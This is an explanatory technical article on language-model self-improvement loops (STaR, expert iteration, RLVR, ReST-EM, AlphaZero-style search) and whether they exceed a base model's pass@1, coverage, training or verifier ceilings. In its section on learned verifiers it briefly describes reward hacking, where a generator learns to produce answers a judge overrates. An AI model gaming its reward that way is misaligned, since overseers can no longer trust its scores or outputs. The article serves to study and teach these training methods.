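# Self-improvement loops between a generator and a verifier, and whether they can exceed the starting model's ceiling

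## What the loop is and what its ceiling means

A self-improvement loop is a training procedure in which a language model generates data for its own further training. The model attempts a set of problems many times, an automatic check picks out the correct attempts, and training on those produces a somewhat better model, which then attempts the problems again. The method is cheap because nobody has to write solutions by hand. But since every solution in the training set came from the model, the loop may only make it more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally.

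In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and classed 340 of them as work on models that improve by training on their own data or rewards. "Recursive self-improvement" usually means something stronger, a process in which each gain makes the system better at producing the next one. Wen (2026), in a second survey with the same title, points out that repeated optimization alone does not amount to this. Whether a loop exceeds the starting model's ceiling is a narrower question and easier to test. But "ceiling" can mean four things, and a loop can exceed one of them while staying under another.

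### One problem, one round

One exercise in HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems, is to add up the odd numbers that stand in even positions in a list of integers, counting positions from zero. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the answer is 12. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used HumanEval to test Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. The 12-billion-parameter Codex had a 0.17 probability of passing this exercise's unit tests in a single attempt. Unit tests run a program on fixed inputs and compare its outputs with the right ones.

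They ran no loop on this problem, but we can use their solve rate of 0.17 to work out what one would do. Suppose the model writes eight programs. One counts positions from one and returns 1 for the list above. Another ignores positions and returns 13. There is about a 77% chance that at least one of the eight is right. A script runs them all against the tests, discards the failures and stores each correct program with the text of the problem. After the script has done the same for thousands of other exercises, the developers retrain the model on the stored problems and programs.

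A harder HumanEval problem asks for a function that undoes a scrambling of text in groups of three characters. Codex solved it in only 0.5% of attempts, so eight attempts would include a correct program about 4% of the time, and the first round would most likely add nothing on this problem. If training on the easier successes raised the solve rate to 5%, eight attempts would include a correct program about one time in three, giving it a fair chance of entering the next training set. A loop may bring harder problems within reach this way, but it cannot guarantee that training on easy problems will raise the solve rate on hard ones.

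Retraining can have this effect because a language model is a probability distribution over text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and multiplying these probabilities along a whole answer gives the probability of that answer. Sampling means drawing an answer at random from the distribution, which is why eight attempts at one problem differ. The solve rate is the total probability of all correct answers. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine these probabilities, to make a chosen set of texts more probable. Probabilities sum to one, so other texts must become less probable overall. Because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, fine-tuning also affects its answers to problems that were not in the training set, for better or worse.

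STaR and expert iteration, two well-known recipes, fine-tune on the successes in this way. Reinforcement learning makes use of the failures as well: it raises the probability of attempts that earn a high reward and lowers the probability of those that earn a low one. When the reward comes from an automatic correctness check, the method goes by the name of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models, introduced the term. Developers had commonly scored outputs with a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The Tulu developers put a checking function in its place. With x for the prompt and y for the model's answer, training maximizes the average of

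v(x, y) − β · KL

where v is 10 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, KL measures how far the model's distribution has drifted from the one it started with, and β sets the price of drifting.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used a variant to train R1-Zero, a model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the model samples 16 answers. A rule scores each one, and the training algorithm subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Leaving aside a separate reward for formatting, if 4 of the 16 are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average, so the question provides no training signal at that step. During training, R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

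### Generator, verifier, proposer

A loop has up to three roles. The generator (also called the solver, prover or policy) writes solutions, and the verifier judges them. The proposer (also called the challenger or conjecturer) writes new problems. Many systems have only a generator and a verifier, including R1-Zero, whose questions came with ground-truth answers or test cases.

Verifiers are either exact or learned. An exact verifier is a program, such as a proof checker or a code interpreter. The strongest exact verifiers are sound, and *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) defines a sound code verifier as one that accepts a program only if the program meets its formal specification. Other automatic checks guarantee less. Unit tests check a program only on the inputs they include, and HumanEval averages 7.7 tests per problem. Comparing a final answer with an answer key doesn't check the reasoning.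 *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) gives the example of a solution that contains the line 9 × 5 = 50 but still ends with the correct answer, 45. An answer-only check accepts this solution, and the next model trains on the bad arithmetic. The paper's method recomputes every step with an algebra program and rejects the solution.

A learned verifier is a trained model. In *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model grades answers from 1 to 10 without an answer key, under instructions to give at most 3 to any answer with a factual, logical or calculation error. Such a judge can handle general-knowledge questions that no program can check. It can also be wrong, and a generator trained against it learns to produce answers the judge overrates, a failure called reward hacking. DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of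 its reasoning training for this reason. Chen, Wang and Qu rank the available signals from formal proof checkers down to a model's unaided opinion of its own work, and they observe that higher-ranked signals go with stronger demonstrated self-improvement. This pattern is only suggestive, because the papers they compare differ in many other ways.

One model can play several roles. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model proposes and solves coding tasks, while a Python interpreter checks both the tasks and the answers. In *Multi-Agent Evolve*, one 3-billion-parameter model is the proposer, generator and verifier.

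The verifier may also supply correct answers, rather than only accept or reject the model's. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model write short programs in the language Lua and predict what each would print. The Lua interpreter then ran them. Programs that the model mispredicted at least once in four tries went into the training set with the interpreter's output as the correct answer, including programs the model never got right. On an exam drawn up afterwards, accuracy rose from 8.3% to 16.7% over three rounds. The interpreter supplied answers that the model had not produced, so the doubt about recycling the model's own solutions is weaker here.

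### Counting attempts

Measuring what a model can reach at all takes more than one attempt per problem. The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the solve rate on a problem is p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts, its pass@1 is 2%. The probability that 64 independent attempts all fail is 0.98^64, or about 0.27, so its pass@64 is about 73%. A problem that the model almost always fails on a single attempt can therefore be well within its range.

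A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) notes that on a dataset with a single problem, pass@k can be calculated from pass@1, so it adds information only when there are multiple problems. For example, a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% at both pass@1 and pass@64. A model that solves every problem half the time also scores 50% at pass@1, but almost 100% at pass@64.

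In practice nobody knows p, so researchers draw n attempts and count the c correct ones. Substituting c/n for p in the formula gives a result that is too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues instead use 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the chance that a random k of the n recorded attempts include a success. It is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated experiments is the true value. For 4 successes in 200 attempts and k = 64, it gives 79%, while substituting c/n gives 73%. This estimator needs at least k attempts per problem, and *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimate is possible with fewer.

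### Four ceilings

The lowest ceiling is the starting model's single-attempt accuracy, its pass@1. Loops routinely exceed it, as R1-Zero did by a large margin on AIME. Users care about this number because they usually ask a question once. But pass@1 would also rise if training only made the model produce more often the correct answers it already produced occasionally.

A second meaning of the ceiling is the base model's coverage, which is its pass@k at a large k. Coverage can be far higher than pass@1. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, solved 0.02% of a set of competition programming problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. A model that gives every text some probability would solve everything with unlimited attempts, so this ceiling exists only for a given number of attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues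 (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use the base model's pass@256 as a practical stand-in for its upper bound.

The ceiling can also mean the level at which ordinary training on the same problems stops helping. A loop with an elaborate verifier may beat the untrained model and still do no better than plain RLVR. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) took a generator that had already converged under standard reinforcement learning and trained it further with a learned verifier that commented on each draft before the generator revised it. First-draft accuracy, measured before any feedback, rose by roughly 30% in relative terms (a rise from 40% to 52% would be 30%). The loop had passed the training plateau, but first-draft accuracy is a pass@1 figure, so it doesn't show whether coverage improved. Schröder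 ran a related control, a single round of training on the same number of programs, all proposed by the base model. The control reached 14.6% and the loop 16.7%, a gap too small to settle whether the repeated rounds helped.

The last ceiling is the competence of the verifier or teacher. Brown and colleagues sampled answers to mathematics problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. As they went from 100 to 10,000 samples per problem, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. But when a reward model or a majority vote chose the final answer, accuracy rose at best from 40.50% to 41.41%. The experiment involved no retraining, but a loop that used the same selectors to fill its training set would train on their mistakes. A stronger model that supplies solutions sets a similar limit. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does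 Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) argues that a teacher in the loop caps any apparent novelty at the teacher's own level and makes it impossible to tell whether the loop itself produced the gain.

Strozzi therefore built a loop with no teacher, in which a model passed the single-attempt ceiling but stayed under the coverage ceiling. The model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, sees two examples of a text transformation, such as reformatting names or dates, and writes a short program to perform it. An exact interpreter tests the program on examples the model has not seen. In each round, the model trains on its own programs that pass. After two rounds, it solved 76 of 200 tasks in a single attempt, up from 51. With eight attempts per task, the trained model solved 53.0% of the tasks and the base model 46.0%. With 64 attempts, the base model solved more, 68.0% to the trained model's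 61.5%. All four independent training runs ended below the base model at 64 attempts, on this set of tasks and on a harder one.

Both numbers can be right. For example, a model might solve one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%. Its average pass@1 is then 16%, and its average pass@64 is about 86%. If training moves the solve rates to 80% and 0.2%, pass@1 rises to 40% while pass@64 falls to about 56%. The model has become much better at the problem it already solved often, but it now almost never solves the other.

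The experiment covers one small model and one artificial language, and Strozzi allows that the result may be specific to this kind of verification, which can reward only programs the model already produces. But Yue and colleagues found the same reversal in RLVR models across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, though researchers dispute how much such comparisons prove. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains at both pass@1 and pass@256 with base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Its method uses pass@k to find problems near or beyond the limit of what the base model can solve, then adds a teacher's guidance on those problems before reinforcement learning begins. The trained models exceeded the coverage ceiling, but they had outside information, so the result does not establish whether a loop without a teacher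 could have done the same.

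## One round: sample, filter and retrain

Many of today's loops follow *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), a method introduced by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022). Language models answer reasoning questions better when they first write out their intermediate steps, called a rationale, but most datasets contain only questions and final answers. *STaR* has a model write the rationales and uses the known answers to decide which ones to keep.

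### STaR, step by step

STaR needs a pretrained language model, a dataset of questions with answers, and a small set of questions, ten for example, that already have rationales. Each round then has four steps:

1. A script places the worked examples in front of every question in the dataset, and the model continues the text with a rationale and an answer. This is few-shot prompting: the examples show the model what to do without changing its parameters.
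2. The script compares each answer with the known one. It keeps the rationales that end in the right answer and discards the others.
3. For every question the model got wrong, the script adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model tries again. If the new rationale reaches the correct answer, the script stores it with the original question and leaves out the hint, as if the model had needed no help.
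4. The developers fine-tune the original pretrained model on everything the script stored. The resulting model begins the next round.

Zelikman and colleagues call the third step rationalization. In one of their prompts, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the options include "mouth", "fruit basket" and "grocery cart". The hint marks "grocery cart" as correct, so the model only has to explain why that answer makes sense. Zelikman and colleagues added this step because the loop without hints eventually stopped solving new problems in its training set. Without hints, a question that the model fails contributes nothing to training, so the model gets no direct help with it in the next round.

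Going back to the original model in the fourth step guards against overfitting, where a model fits the quirks of its training examples and does worse on new questions. It also means only data passes from one round to the next. The developers use the improved model to generate a better training set, then discard the model.

### Filtering as a policy gradient

STaR resembles ordinary fine-tuning on filtered data, but it is also close to a basic form of reinforcement learning. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model produces output y, including the rationale, given question x. The function R(x, y) is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The solve rate s(x) is then the sum of π(y|x) · R(x, y) over all possible outputs y.

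To raise the solve rate, we need its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters increases it fastest. Since the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π,

∇s(x) = Σ R(x, y) · ∇π(y|x) = Σ π(y|x) · R(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x)

The last expression is an average over the model's own outputs, so we can estimate it by sampling. A wrong attempt has R = 0 and drops out. A correct attempt contributes ∇log π(y|x), the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning on that text would move the parameters. Discarding the wrong attempts and taking one small fine-tuning step on the correct ones is therefore, up to a scale factor, a policy-gradient step with a reward of 0 or 1.

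STaR only approximates this. It takes many training steps on the same batch of rationales, even though an older version of the model generated them. It also uses greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token, so it makes only one attempt per question without a hint. Unlike the method behind R1-Zero, STaR doesn't give wrong answers a negative weight, so they lose probability only because correct ones gain it.

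### What GPT-J gained

These experiments used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that is very weak by present standards. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it answered 36.6% of questions correctly with few-shot rationales. Fine-tuning it to give answers directly raised its score to 60.0%. STaR reached 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, which is 30 times larger.

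That comparison somewhat overstates the loop's benefit. GPT-3 had learned to answer directly, without a rationale, so the near tie reflects the value of written reasoning as well as the loop. CommonsenseQA also filters reasoning poorly. Each question has five options, so a model that guesses will be right about 20% of the time, and STaR then trains on whatever reasoning preceded the correct guess. Some accepted rationales were circular, with the model stating only that the answer must have a certain property and that one option has it.

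Addition is a cleaner test, because a mistake in the working nearly always produces a wrong sum. GPT-J had to add two numbers of one to five digits each, writing out every column and carry. With few-shot prompting, it got less than 1% of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. One round with hints raised its accuracy on two-digit sums to 32%. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5% of all sums right, while a GPT-J trained on 10,000 sums without any working reached 76.3%. Without hints, the model was generally poor at sums of a given length until it was good at sums one digit shorter.

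On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, STaR raised accuracy from 3.1% to 10.1%, and hints added another 0.6 points. The loop needs a model that can already solve some of the problems. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not get the loop started even on addition.

### Tree search as the teacher

Zelikman and colleagues were inspired by expert iteration, a method for learning board games that trains a network on better moves than it would have chosen. STaR instead trains the model on its own attempts, with the failures removed.

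*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) applied the method to Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a hexagonal grid, each trying to connect two opposite edges. The apprentice is a neural network that immediately assigns a probability to each move in a position. The expert is a tree search that simulates 10,000 continuations from the position, simulating more of them for moves that have gone well so far, and chooses the move it explored most. In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to generate positions, the expert chooses a move in each one, and the apprentice learns to imitate those choices. The updated apprentice then guides the expert's next searches toward promising moves, which makes the expert stronger too.

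Guidance from the network improved the search far more than extra simulations did. The guided search won 97% of its games against an unguided one, whereas doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search gave a win rate of only 56%. Later apprentices comfortably beat earlier experts, even without searching. The final expert won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former Olympiad champion program, with 10,000 search iterations per move on each side.

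Anthony and colleagues point out that the gap between apprentice and expert limits what the apprentice can gain in one round. The expert's competence sets this ceiling, but in expert iteration the expert improves along with the apprentice.

DeepMind independently developed the same idea for Go. AlphaGo Zero started from random play, and its network learned to match the move probabilities produced by the search and to predict the winner. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports that the trained network had an Elo rating of 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. DeepMind (2017) described each iteration as a small improvement that also raised the quality of the next self-play games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and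 colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi with AlphaZero. With 5,000 specialized processors generating games, AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, and once fully trained it lost none of their 100 games.

These loops started from random play and ended up stronger than every human player, so the starting model's ability did not limit them. But board games have features that most language tasks lack. The rules provide a perfect simulator, so a search can look at the consequences of a move before choosing it. They also score every finished game without error. There are few legal moves. Anthony and colleagues used a Hex board with 81 cells, so 10,000 simulations allow more than 100 for each legal move. Self-play also supplies endless new positions against an opponent of the right strength, so no one has to write problems.

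A language model usually chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step, and no rule determines whether a partial argument is likely to succeed. Its training problems typically come from a fixed set. A proof checker or a set of unit tests can score a finished answer exactly, but it doesn't reduce the number of choices, predict whether a partial argument will succeed, or supply new problems.

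Search can also find moves that the network considered very unlikely. Anthony and colleagues used a formula that guarantees the search tries every legal move in the current position at least once, and AlphaGo Zero added random noise for a similar purpose. If one of these moves turns out well, it can become the next training target. Filtering cannot find an answer that the model never produces.

### More samples, and what the filter discards

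In *STaR*, the model got one attempt at each question and at most one hint. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) dropped the hints and sampled many attempts per question. Their method, ReST-EM, drew 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and 64 to each of 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS dataset. It kept at most 10 correct solutions per problem and, like STaR, retrained from the base model every time. The models were versions of Google's PaLM 2.

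On MATH, the largest model reached 41.9% after three rounds. To test whether repeating rounds helped, Singh and colleagues also ran a single round with three times as many samples per problem. It reached 40.3%, a small difference in favor of repeated rounds. In a related experiment, training on 4,000 questions gave slightly worse results than training on 2,000, which they thought might be due to variance between runs. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second made the model worse even though accuracy on the training problems kept rising. They suspect overfitting, since APPS has about a third as many problems as MATH.

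The trained model also had higher pass@k than the base model at every k plotted, usually with the largest lead at k = 1. But Strozzi's small model did worse after training when given 64 attempts, so filtering and retraining does not always affect coverage the same way. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not raise pass@1 to the level of pass@k at a large k.

They had tried hints in preliminary experiments and found many more false positives, solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning. A model that already knows the answer can write a plausible solution that ends in it without working it out. In *AdaSTaR*, Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) also turned hints off for mathematics because hints lowered accuracy.

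AdaSTaR deals with a different weakness, which is that easy problems tend to fill the training set. A problem the model solves 80% of the time yields 40 times as many correct samples as one it solves 2% of the time. When Koh and colleagues ran STaR for ten rounds on a set of science questions, the easier questions entered training 10 to 13 times and the hard ones once or twice. The imbalance also tended to persist, with 72.4% of the questions in the least-trained quarter still there three rounds later.

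AdaSTaR addresses this by choosing the questions for each round from a queue. Questions that have waited longest come first, with ties going to those with the lowest solve rate. But hard questions also bring in more false positives, so AdaSTaR repeats easier questions more often while the model is weak. If the model's accuracy on the current batch is 50%, only the top quarter of the batch (0.5 squared) moves back in the queue. The remaining questions, which tend to be easier, keep their places and soon come up again. As accuracy rises, this repetition fades out.

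AdaSTaR had the best or joint best accuracy on all six benchmarks and used, on average, 58.6% less training compute than the most accurate alternative. Without the safeguard for weak models, its average accuracy dropped from 77.8% to 68.3%, below the 75.9% of the same loop with random selection. Most of that drop came from one causal reasoning benchmark, where accuracy fell from 95.6% to 52.4%, so it's hard to say how much the safeguard matters in general.

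The experiments also compared retraining from the base model with continuing from the latest one. Koh and colleagues got better accuracy by continuing, with less compute. Singh and colleagues found little difference on APPS, but the models retrained from the base did much better on HumanEval, which was not part of the training. Continuing may therefore be better for the task being trained, and restarting for other tasks.

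The loop may also worsen calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A loop that trains only on correct solutions never shows the model an incorrect one. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) argue in *EPICAR* that this makes models overconfident. They asked each model whether its own answer was correct, took the probability of "yes" as its confidence, and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, STaR raised accuracy from 40.7% to 43.2%, while the gap grew from 9 to 27 percentage points.

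Their own results show that this does not always happen. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model the gap hardly changed, and in a Qwen3 model of similar size it shrank slightly. Their method, EpiCaR, uses only correct attempts to train the model to solve problems, but uses both correct and incorrect attempts to train it to judge its own answers. With EpiCaR, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 43.5% accuracy with a gap of 14 points. In the smallest models, however, the gap grew, in one case from 10 to 30 points.

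### The idealized round

To see what filtering can achieve by itself, imagine a round without practical limits. The verifier never makes a mistake, the model can make as many attempts as we like, and retraining reproduces the filtered solutions in exactly the proportions in which they occur, separately for each problem. The derivation of ReST-EM by Singh and colleagues leads to this case. Its sampling step multiplies the old probability of each output by its reward, and its training step fits the model to the result. With a reward of 0 or 1, this gives

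new(y|x) = old(y|x) · 1[y correct] / s(x)

where 1[y correct] is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for any other, and s(x) is the old solve rate. Dividing by s(x) makes the probabilities sum to one again.

Suppose a model produces one correct solution to a problem 8% of the time, another 2% of the time, and wrong solutions the remaining 90% of the time, so its solve rate is 10%. After the round, it produces the two correct solutions 80% and 20% of the time, and no wrong ones. A third correct solution that had zero probability before the round still has zero probability.

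A second round on the same problem changes nothing. Every attempt is now correct, so the filter removes none of them and the formula divides by one. The first solution remains four times as probable as the second, because the filter checks only correctness and both solutions pass. If the initial solve rate was zero, there is nothing to train on and the formula does not apply.

The ideal round therefore raises pass@1 to 100% on every problem the model could ever solve and leaves the others unchanged. It exceeds the single-attempt ceiling, but not the coverage ceiling with unlimited attempts. It also never lowers coverage, so when a real loop does, as Strozzi's did, the cause must be something the ideal round leaves out, such as the limited number of samples or the parameters that all problems share.

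Anything beyond this has to come from one of three sources outside the formula. The first is search, which can find solutions that the model alone would not produce. The second is outside information, such as a hint from the answer key, which changes the prompt and may make an almost impossible solution quite probable. The third is learning that carries over from one problem to another, since the model uses the same weights for all of them.

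*RL-STaR* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a case small enough to follow by hand. It has two problems, each with a two-step solution. The correct route passes through an intermediate result A for problem 1 and B for problem 2. The model takes the right step 60% of the time, and its second step depends only on the intermediate result, not the original question. On problem 1, it gets both steps right in 36% of attempts. In another 16%, it makes two mistakes that cancel out, going through B and still arriving at the right answer. A check of the final answer accepts both kinds of solution.

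With problem 1 alone, a second round would change nothing, and the faulty route would remain. But problem 2 also has lucky solutions, which pass through A. Among all accepted solutions that go through A, correct ones outnumber lucky ones by 36 to 16, so the retrained model takes the right step from A 69% of the time. Two more rounds raise this to 84% and then 96%. Repeated rounds keep helping because the problems share steps, so training on each one corrects mistakes on the other.

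This depends on the model being better than chance at the start. At 50% per step, correct and lucky solutions are equally common, and the loop has nothing to amplify. For longer solutions, Chang and colleagues prove that the loop can recover if one step starts at chance level but makes no progress if two do. They trained small language models on simple tasks, such as pairing up the digits of two binary strings. Accuracy rose roughly as predicted, though somewhat faster. It even rose a little with two steps at chance, because the models exaggerated whichever steps were most frequent in their training data. We can infer little from the proof about a large model that can see everything it has written so far, but the work shows how a loop can keep improving after the ideal round would have stopped.

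Real language models give every text some probability, so in practice the sampling budget limits the loop. If the solve rate on each of 7,500 problems were one in a million, 32 attempts at each would produce a correct solution only about once every four rounds. Sampling settings can also reduce the probability of some solutions to exactly zero. Singh and colleagues drew each token from the 40 most probable, which rules out any solution that needs a less likely token, and greedy decoding allows only one output per prompt.

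More varied sampling can backfire when the filter checks only final answers. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling at higher temperatures, which makes improbable tokens more likely, as an alternative to hints. GPT-J then reached more correct answers through bad reasoning, and training on these solutions made the model worse. On addition, its written working gradually became nonsense. Singh and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, one of the settings that had hurt GPT-J, and PaLM 2 still improved, perhaps because a stronger model reaches fewer of its right answers by luck.

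## Why checking can teach solving

Most of the loops described so far used a check from outside the model, such as an answer key, unit tests or the rules of a board game. Many problems have no such check, so some loops, like *Multi-Agent Evolve*, have the model judge its own solutions instead. Judging a solution can be easier than writing one, so a model may recognize a right answer that it failed to produce itself. For example, completing a Sudoku grid takes trial and error, but checking a completed grid only means looking for repeated digits.

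### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a generator's accuracy would improve if we kept only the answers its verifier likes. Let J(f) be the average accuracy of a generator f. A verifier g gives each answer y to a question x a score, and a function w turns the score into a weight, for example 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones. Reweighting the generator's answers gives a new distribution,

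f[g](y|x) ∝ f(y|x) · w(score of y)

where ∝ means that we rescale the right-hand side so that the probabilities sum to one. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy gained:

gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f)

When f and g are the same model, this is the gain available from self-improvement.

In one example problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, so the correct answer is $10. A model writes five answers, and three are correct. The verifier accepts two of the correct answers and one wrong answer that adds an invented $2 bonus. Keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy from 60% to 66.7%, a gap of 6.7 percentage points, even though the verifier misjudged two of the five answers.

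A little algebra shows why. If the verifier accepts a share a of correct solutions and a share b of wrong ones, and the solve rate is s, then the share of accepted solutions that are correct is

a·s / (a·s + b·(1 − s))

This is larger than s whenever a is larger than b, unless s is 0 or 1. So even an inaccurate verifier is enough if it accepts correct solutions at a higher rate than wrong ones.

Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible. In the babysitting example, accuracy rose by 6.7 points out of a possible 40, so the relative gap is about 17%. They measure both gaps before any retraining, because retraining can raise scores for other reasons. In one experiment, two models became more accurate than the filtered answers they had trained on, simply because they had learned to put the answer in the required format.

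### Where the gap appears

The main experiments used pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. On math problems, the smallest models had no positive gap under nearly every judging method, even though they got some questions right. When larger models reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gap is linear in the logarithm of compute, so each doubling of compute would add about the same amount. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

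They also paired generators and verifiers of different sizes. In one version of the test, accuracy rose by 24.9 points when Qwen2-72B judged Qwen2-0.5B's answers. It rose by only 2.4 points when the 72B model judged its own answers, and fell by 4.1 points when the 0.5B model judged the 72B model's answers.

A strong generator's mistakes are harder to catch. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong math solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, while the rest of a strong model's solution tends to be consistent with its mistake. On harder problems, verifiers rejected more of the correct solutions. They often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so a verifier that got the problem wrong could reject a correct solution.

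Models seem to be somewhat better at checking than at solving, even on very hard mathematics. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions step by step. On most problems, the share of steps a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. This comparison is a weak test, however, because a model that approved every step would match the share it had written correctly, and one that rejected every step would exceed it if most steps were wrong.

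The gap also varies by task. Song and colleagues found that Qwen2-72B solved 8.8% of 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, and that filtering its answers by its own judgments raised this by 17 percentage points. The smaller Qwen2 models had almost no gap. Sudoku is easy to check in principle, but the model still has to carry out the check. Song and colleagues suspect that most models had seen examples of checking math during pretraining, but not of checking Sudoku.

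On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every Qwen2 model, although their accuracy ranged from 6.5% to 41.5%. Song and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that a model has either learned a fact or it hasn't, and judging its own answer adds little. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them after every pass through the data. These models, however, learned to confirm a fact before they could recall it, and the difference usually closed with more training. Later training on unrelated facts could reopen it, because recall faded faster than recognition.

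But Davidson and colleagues mainly compared how accurately models confirm facts with how accurately they recall them, which is different from measuring the gain from filtering. A model may recognize the right name when a user suggests it and yet never produce it when sampling, so filtering its samples would not recover the name.

Song and colleagues also ran the loop, retraining Qwen1.5 models on their own accepted answers to grade-school math problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same pace in small and large models. The models still made mistakes, but their judgments no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. In the 7B model, pass@k rose at small k and fell at large k, as it did in Strozzi's loop with an exact verifier. Song and colleagues suggest that the model may fail to recognize rare correct answers, so it settles on a wrong answer to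 some questions.

### What a model gains by sharpening

A model that trains on its own judgments receives no new information about which answers are correct, because of a result in information theory called the data-processing inequality. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that the gain from self-training is computational. The model can already produce better answers, but finding them takes many attempts, and training lets it produce them in fewer.

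They call this process sharpening. Training moves probability onto the answers that the model itself rates most highly. The rating, or self-reward, could be a score that the model gives when asked to act as a judge, or the share of its attempts that agree on an answer. Their theory uses a simpler one, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer:

r(x, y) = log π(y|x)

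A model can easily calculate the probability it assigns to a given answer, but finding the most probable answer can be very hard. Suppose a model starts its answer with word A 60% of the time and with word B 40% of the time. After A, it chooses evenly among ten continuations. After B, it always continues the same way. Greedy decoding picks A and produces an answer with a probability of 6%, although the answer starting with B has a probability of 40%. If we sample ten answers and keep the most probable, we get the B answer 99.4% of the time. Fine-tuning on answers chosen this way can teach the model to give the B answer in a single attempt.

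The number of samples needed depends on how probable the top-rated answer was to begin with. Writing y*(x) for the most probable answer to x, Huang and colleagues define a coverage coefficient:

C = average over prompts of 1 / π(y*(x)|x)

Despite its name, C differs from coverage in the pass@k sense because it doesn't depend on which answers are correct. In the example above, C is 2.5. Prompts with a very improbable top answer dominate the average. If the top answer has a probability of 50% on half of the prompts and 0.1% on the other half, C is 501. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only draws samples and observes their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to C. Fine-tuning on the best of many samples comes close to this minimum, so it works well when C is small. However, C can grow exponentially with answer length.

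Reinforcement learning can sometimes make the number of samples needed independent of C by deliberately exploring unusual answers. The proof requires the model's probabilities to have a simple enough structure that each answer it tries also provides information about others. It also requires the most probable answer to be ahead of every other answer by a clear margin. Even then, exploration only finds the answer that was already most probable under the original model.

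The theory doesn't guarantee that this answer is correct, so Huang and colleagues tested it. They drew 50 answers per question and kept the most probable one. This beat a single random answer for every combination of model and task, but it did not always beat greedy decoding. With GPT-3.5 on grade-school math, this method tended to pick short answers with little written reasoning, and accuracy could fall as the number of samples grew. They then fine-tuned Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on its most probable answers to MATH problems. Its accuracy was about 19% higher, in relative terms, than the original model's with greedy decoding, but on grade-school problems the gain was under 2%. Both figures come from the best checkpoint during training, so they somewhat overstate the gains.

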